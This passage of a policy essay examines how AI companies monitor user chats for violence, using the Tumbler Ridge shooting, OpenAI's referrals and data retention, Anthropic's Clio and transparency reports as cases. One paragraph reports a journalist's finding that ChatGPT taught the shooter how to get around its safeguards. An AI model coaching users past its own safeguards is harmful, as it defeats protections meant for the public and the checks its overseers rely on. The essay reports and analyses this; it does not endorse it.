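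Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, since the police would have had to find her and have grounds to act. The decision also looks easier now than it did in June 2025, when the reviewers did not know which banned user would go on to kill someone. To judge it fairly, an outsider would need to read the conversations and compare them with others that OpenAI did and did not refer.

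British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. An American journalist nevertheless obtained some of the conversations. He found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. If he is right, withholding the conversations protects OpenAI as well as the shooter's privacy. In October the province's privacy commissioner said that OpenAI was challenging an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

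A court may settle some of this. In September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in California, claiming that the company had a duty to warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what he means. Leyton-Brown similarly says that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of the speaker during the conversation, while a chatbot only continues it, so the company needs a separate system to assess the speaker.

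### The case for watching and the case against it

The best argument for scanning is that the company may be the only one to see a plan before someone carries it out. Rijo describes a case in Brazil, where a 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody. He now wears an electronic tag and may not go near his son.

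He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the court can't see whether he kept returning to the idea or the chatbot encouraged him. A company should hand over both sides of any conversation it refers, even when they make its product look bad.

How much companies should report depends partly on what the police can handle. According to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*, a YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024, that the authorities would be "inundated" if YouTube reported all the hate speech it removes. Hate speech is far more common than plans to kill, and YouTube saves money by reporting less. But police who receive thousands of weak tips may well overlook a serious one.

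One argument against scanning conversations is that it may deter people who need to talk. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts should be able to tell somebody, but he may keep quiet if he thinks a stranger will read his messages and call the police. How many people react this way is unknown. Watching for risk that develops slowly makes the problem worse because a system has to consider more of what a person has written, though it should also catch dangers that no single message reveals. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that recognise risk as it emerges over time.

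Someone who plans carefully can also avoid the scanning by running a freely available model on their own computer, where no company sees what they type. This weakens the case for scanning, but not as much as it may seem, because dangerous people are often careless. Van Rootselaar, for example, went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her.

Scanning conversations for a short list of grave harms to other people seems justified, provided that a person reviews each case before the company acts. The justification gets weaker as the list grows. A filter that detects threats to kill can also be set to detect drug use, tax evasion or plans to join a protest, and a government that knows the filter exists may ask the company to add these to the list. Publishing the list would at least let people see what has been added.

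### Conversations kept for one purpose and used for another

A court may stop a company from deleting its users' conversations. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because the newspaper wanted it as possible evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves and that had nothing to do with the newspaper. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The remaining details may still identify someone, as they may in an anonymous staff report.

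British Columbia's lawsuit would be hopeless for lack of evidence if OpenAI had deleted the shooter's chats. The sensible rule is for a company to keep the conversations that led to a ban or a referral until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed, and to delete the rest quickly so that it can't be forced to hand them over.

A company may also use the conversations it keeps to make money. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. She warned that advertising built on that archive could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She worried about where the incentives would lead but did not claim that OpenAI was already doing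 this. OpenAI said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations.

Her warning applies to safety scanning too, because a classifier that detects despair so that a company can offer help could also detect who is easy to sell to. The company can separate the two uses by keeping safety scores out of its advertising system and having an outside auditor check that they stay out, since users can't check this themselves.

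### Studying use without reading anyone's chats

For some purposes the company doesn't need to know who wrote what. Anthropic published a method called Clio in December 2024 that looks for patterns across many conversations without showing analysts the conversations themselves. It works in five steps:

1. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
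2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary, again without personal details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users.
5. Claude checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify someone.

Anthropic tested the grouping on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. To test privacy, Anthropic looked for personal details at each stage and found that they became rarer as the process went on. Claude did much of this checking as well as the writing, so it could miss a kind of detail that it doesn't recognise as private in both tasks.

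OpenAI used a different method for a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. Models sorted messages from more than a million conversations into categories that the researchers had chosen, and no researcher read the messages. Fixed categories make it easy to follow a trend, but they only measure what researchers thought to look for. Clio can reveal uses that nobody expected. For example, it found a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines, although no single conversation looked like a breach of the rules.

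Neither method can replace the scanning described above. If 1 conversation in 100,000 concerned a violent plan, a sample of a million would contain about ten, probably too different from one another to form a group. Clio would drop them, since it protects privacy partly by omitting anything that only a few people do. Clio is better at revealing errors in a company's filter. Anthropic found, for instance, that its safeguards sometimes flagged people discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

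Users' privacy also depends on who is using the system. Anthropic banned the spam network, so its staff must be able to trace a group of conversations back to accounts when they enforce the rules. Users are trusting Anthropic to limit who can do this, and outsiders can't verify the limits from a published summary. A model also still processes every conversation in the sample.

### What the published figures leave out

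One of the two main ways companies tell the public about their monitoring is through threat reports, which describe particular cases of misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts that promoted a supposedly Israeli think tank and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Such reports help other companies and journalists recognise the same operation elsewhere. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it has no reason to include one in which it banned the wrong person.

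OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 government requests for the second half of 2025, excluding US national security requests, which the law allows companies to publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309, including only one of the ten that claimed an emergency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 requests for the first half of 2026, more than two and a half times as many.

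These figures cover cases in which the authorities approached OpenAI. They exclude cases in which OpenAI went to the police, which is the decision that mattered at Tumbler Ridge. The transparency page does count one kind of report that OpenAI initiates, the 126,597 it sent to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the same six months. US law requires those reports, but OpenAI decides for itself when to report a violent plan. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that several reports may concern the same user or image, so the total is not a count of offenders.

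The only figure OpenAI has given on violence is more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or any earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular figures.

| Stage | What OpenAI publishes | What outsiders would still need |
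|---|---|---|
| Flags and reviews | Yearly data on moderation in the EU | Flags for violence worldwide, and the share that reviewers dismissed |
| Bans | The EU data; selected cases in threat reports | Bans for violence, appeals against them and the share that succeeded |
| Referrals | "Over 200" in one quarter | Totals by country, time from flag to referral, and the share that the police found credible |
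| Government requests | Half-yearly totals | How often the user learned of the request |
| Missed cases | Facts about single cases, after an attack | Every known attack by someone whose account the company had already flagged |

In the EU data, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions over one piece of content, so the number of suspensions doesn't show how many people lost access.

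Missed cases are the hardest to count. In the invented example, the filter misses 1,200 planners among almost 1.2 billion unflagged users, or about one in a million. An auditor who read the chats of 10,000 unflagged users would have only a 1% chance of reading a planner's chats, and would invade the privacy of all 10,000. Working backwards from known attacks takes less work and intrudes on far fewer people, but it finds only the plans that somebody carried out or the police uncovered. An auditor can also reread a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed to check whether the reviewers apply the threshold consistently.

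### The six questions applied

In both columns, the company is watching its users.

| Question | Scanning for violence | Clio |
|---|---|---|
| Does the watcher see the conduct that matters? | Partly: it sees what people write, but not what they do or what they write elsewhere | Only patterns that many users share |
| Do the watched know the rules? | Partly: OpenAI publishes its criteria in general terms | Partly: the method is public, but users can't tell whether a chat was in the sample |
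| Can the watcher report without punishment? | Uncertain for a reviewer who thinks that a manager wrongly decided against a referral | Uncertain for an analyst who finds something embarrassing |
| Does the report reach someone independent? | Only if OpenAI refers the case | No, unless Anthropic publishes it |
| Must that person answer or act? | Not to OpenAI or the user, though the police have their own duties | No |
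| Can the watched inspect the watcher? | Hardly: they can appeal a ban but can't learn who read their chats | No |

A user whose conversations are scanned may have to answer to the police and the courts for what he wrote, but no one in particular holds the company accountable for the cases it dismisses. The public learned of one dismissed case, at Tumbler Ridge, only because the user went on to kill eight people. An outside reviewer could check the company's decisions in a sample of dismissed and referred cases, but would have to read some private conversations to do so.
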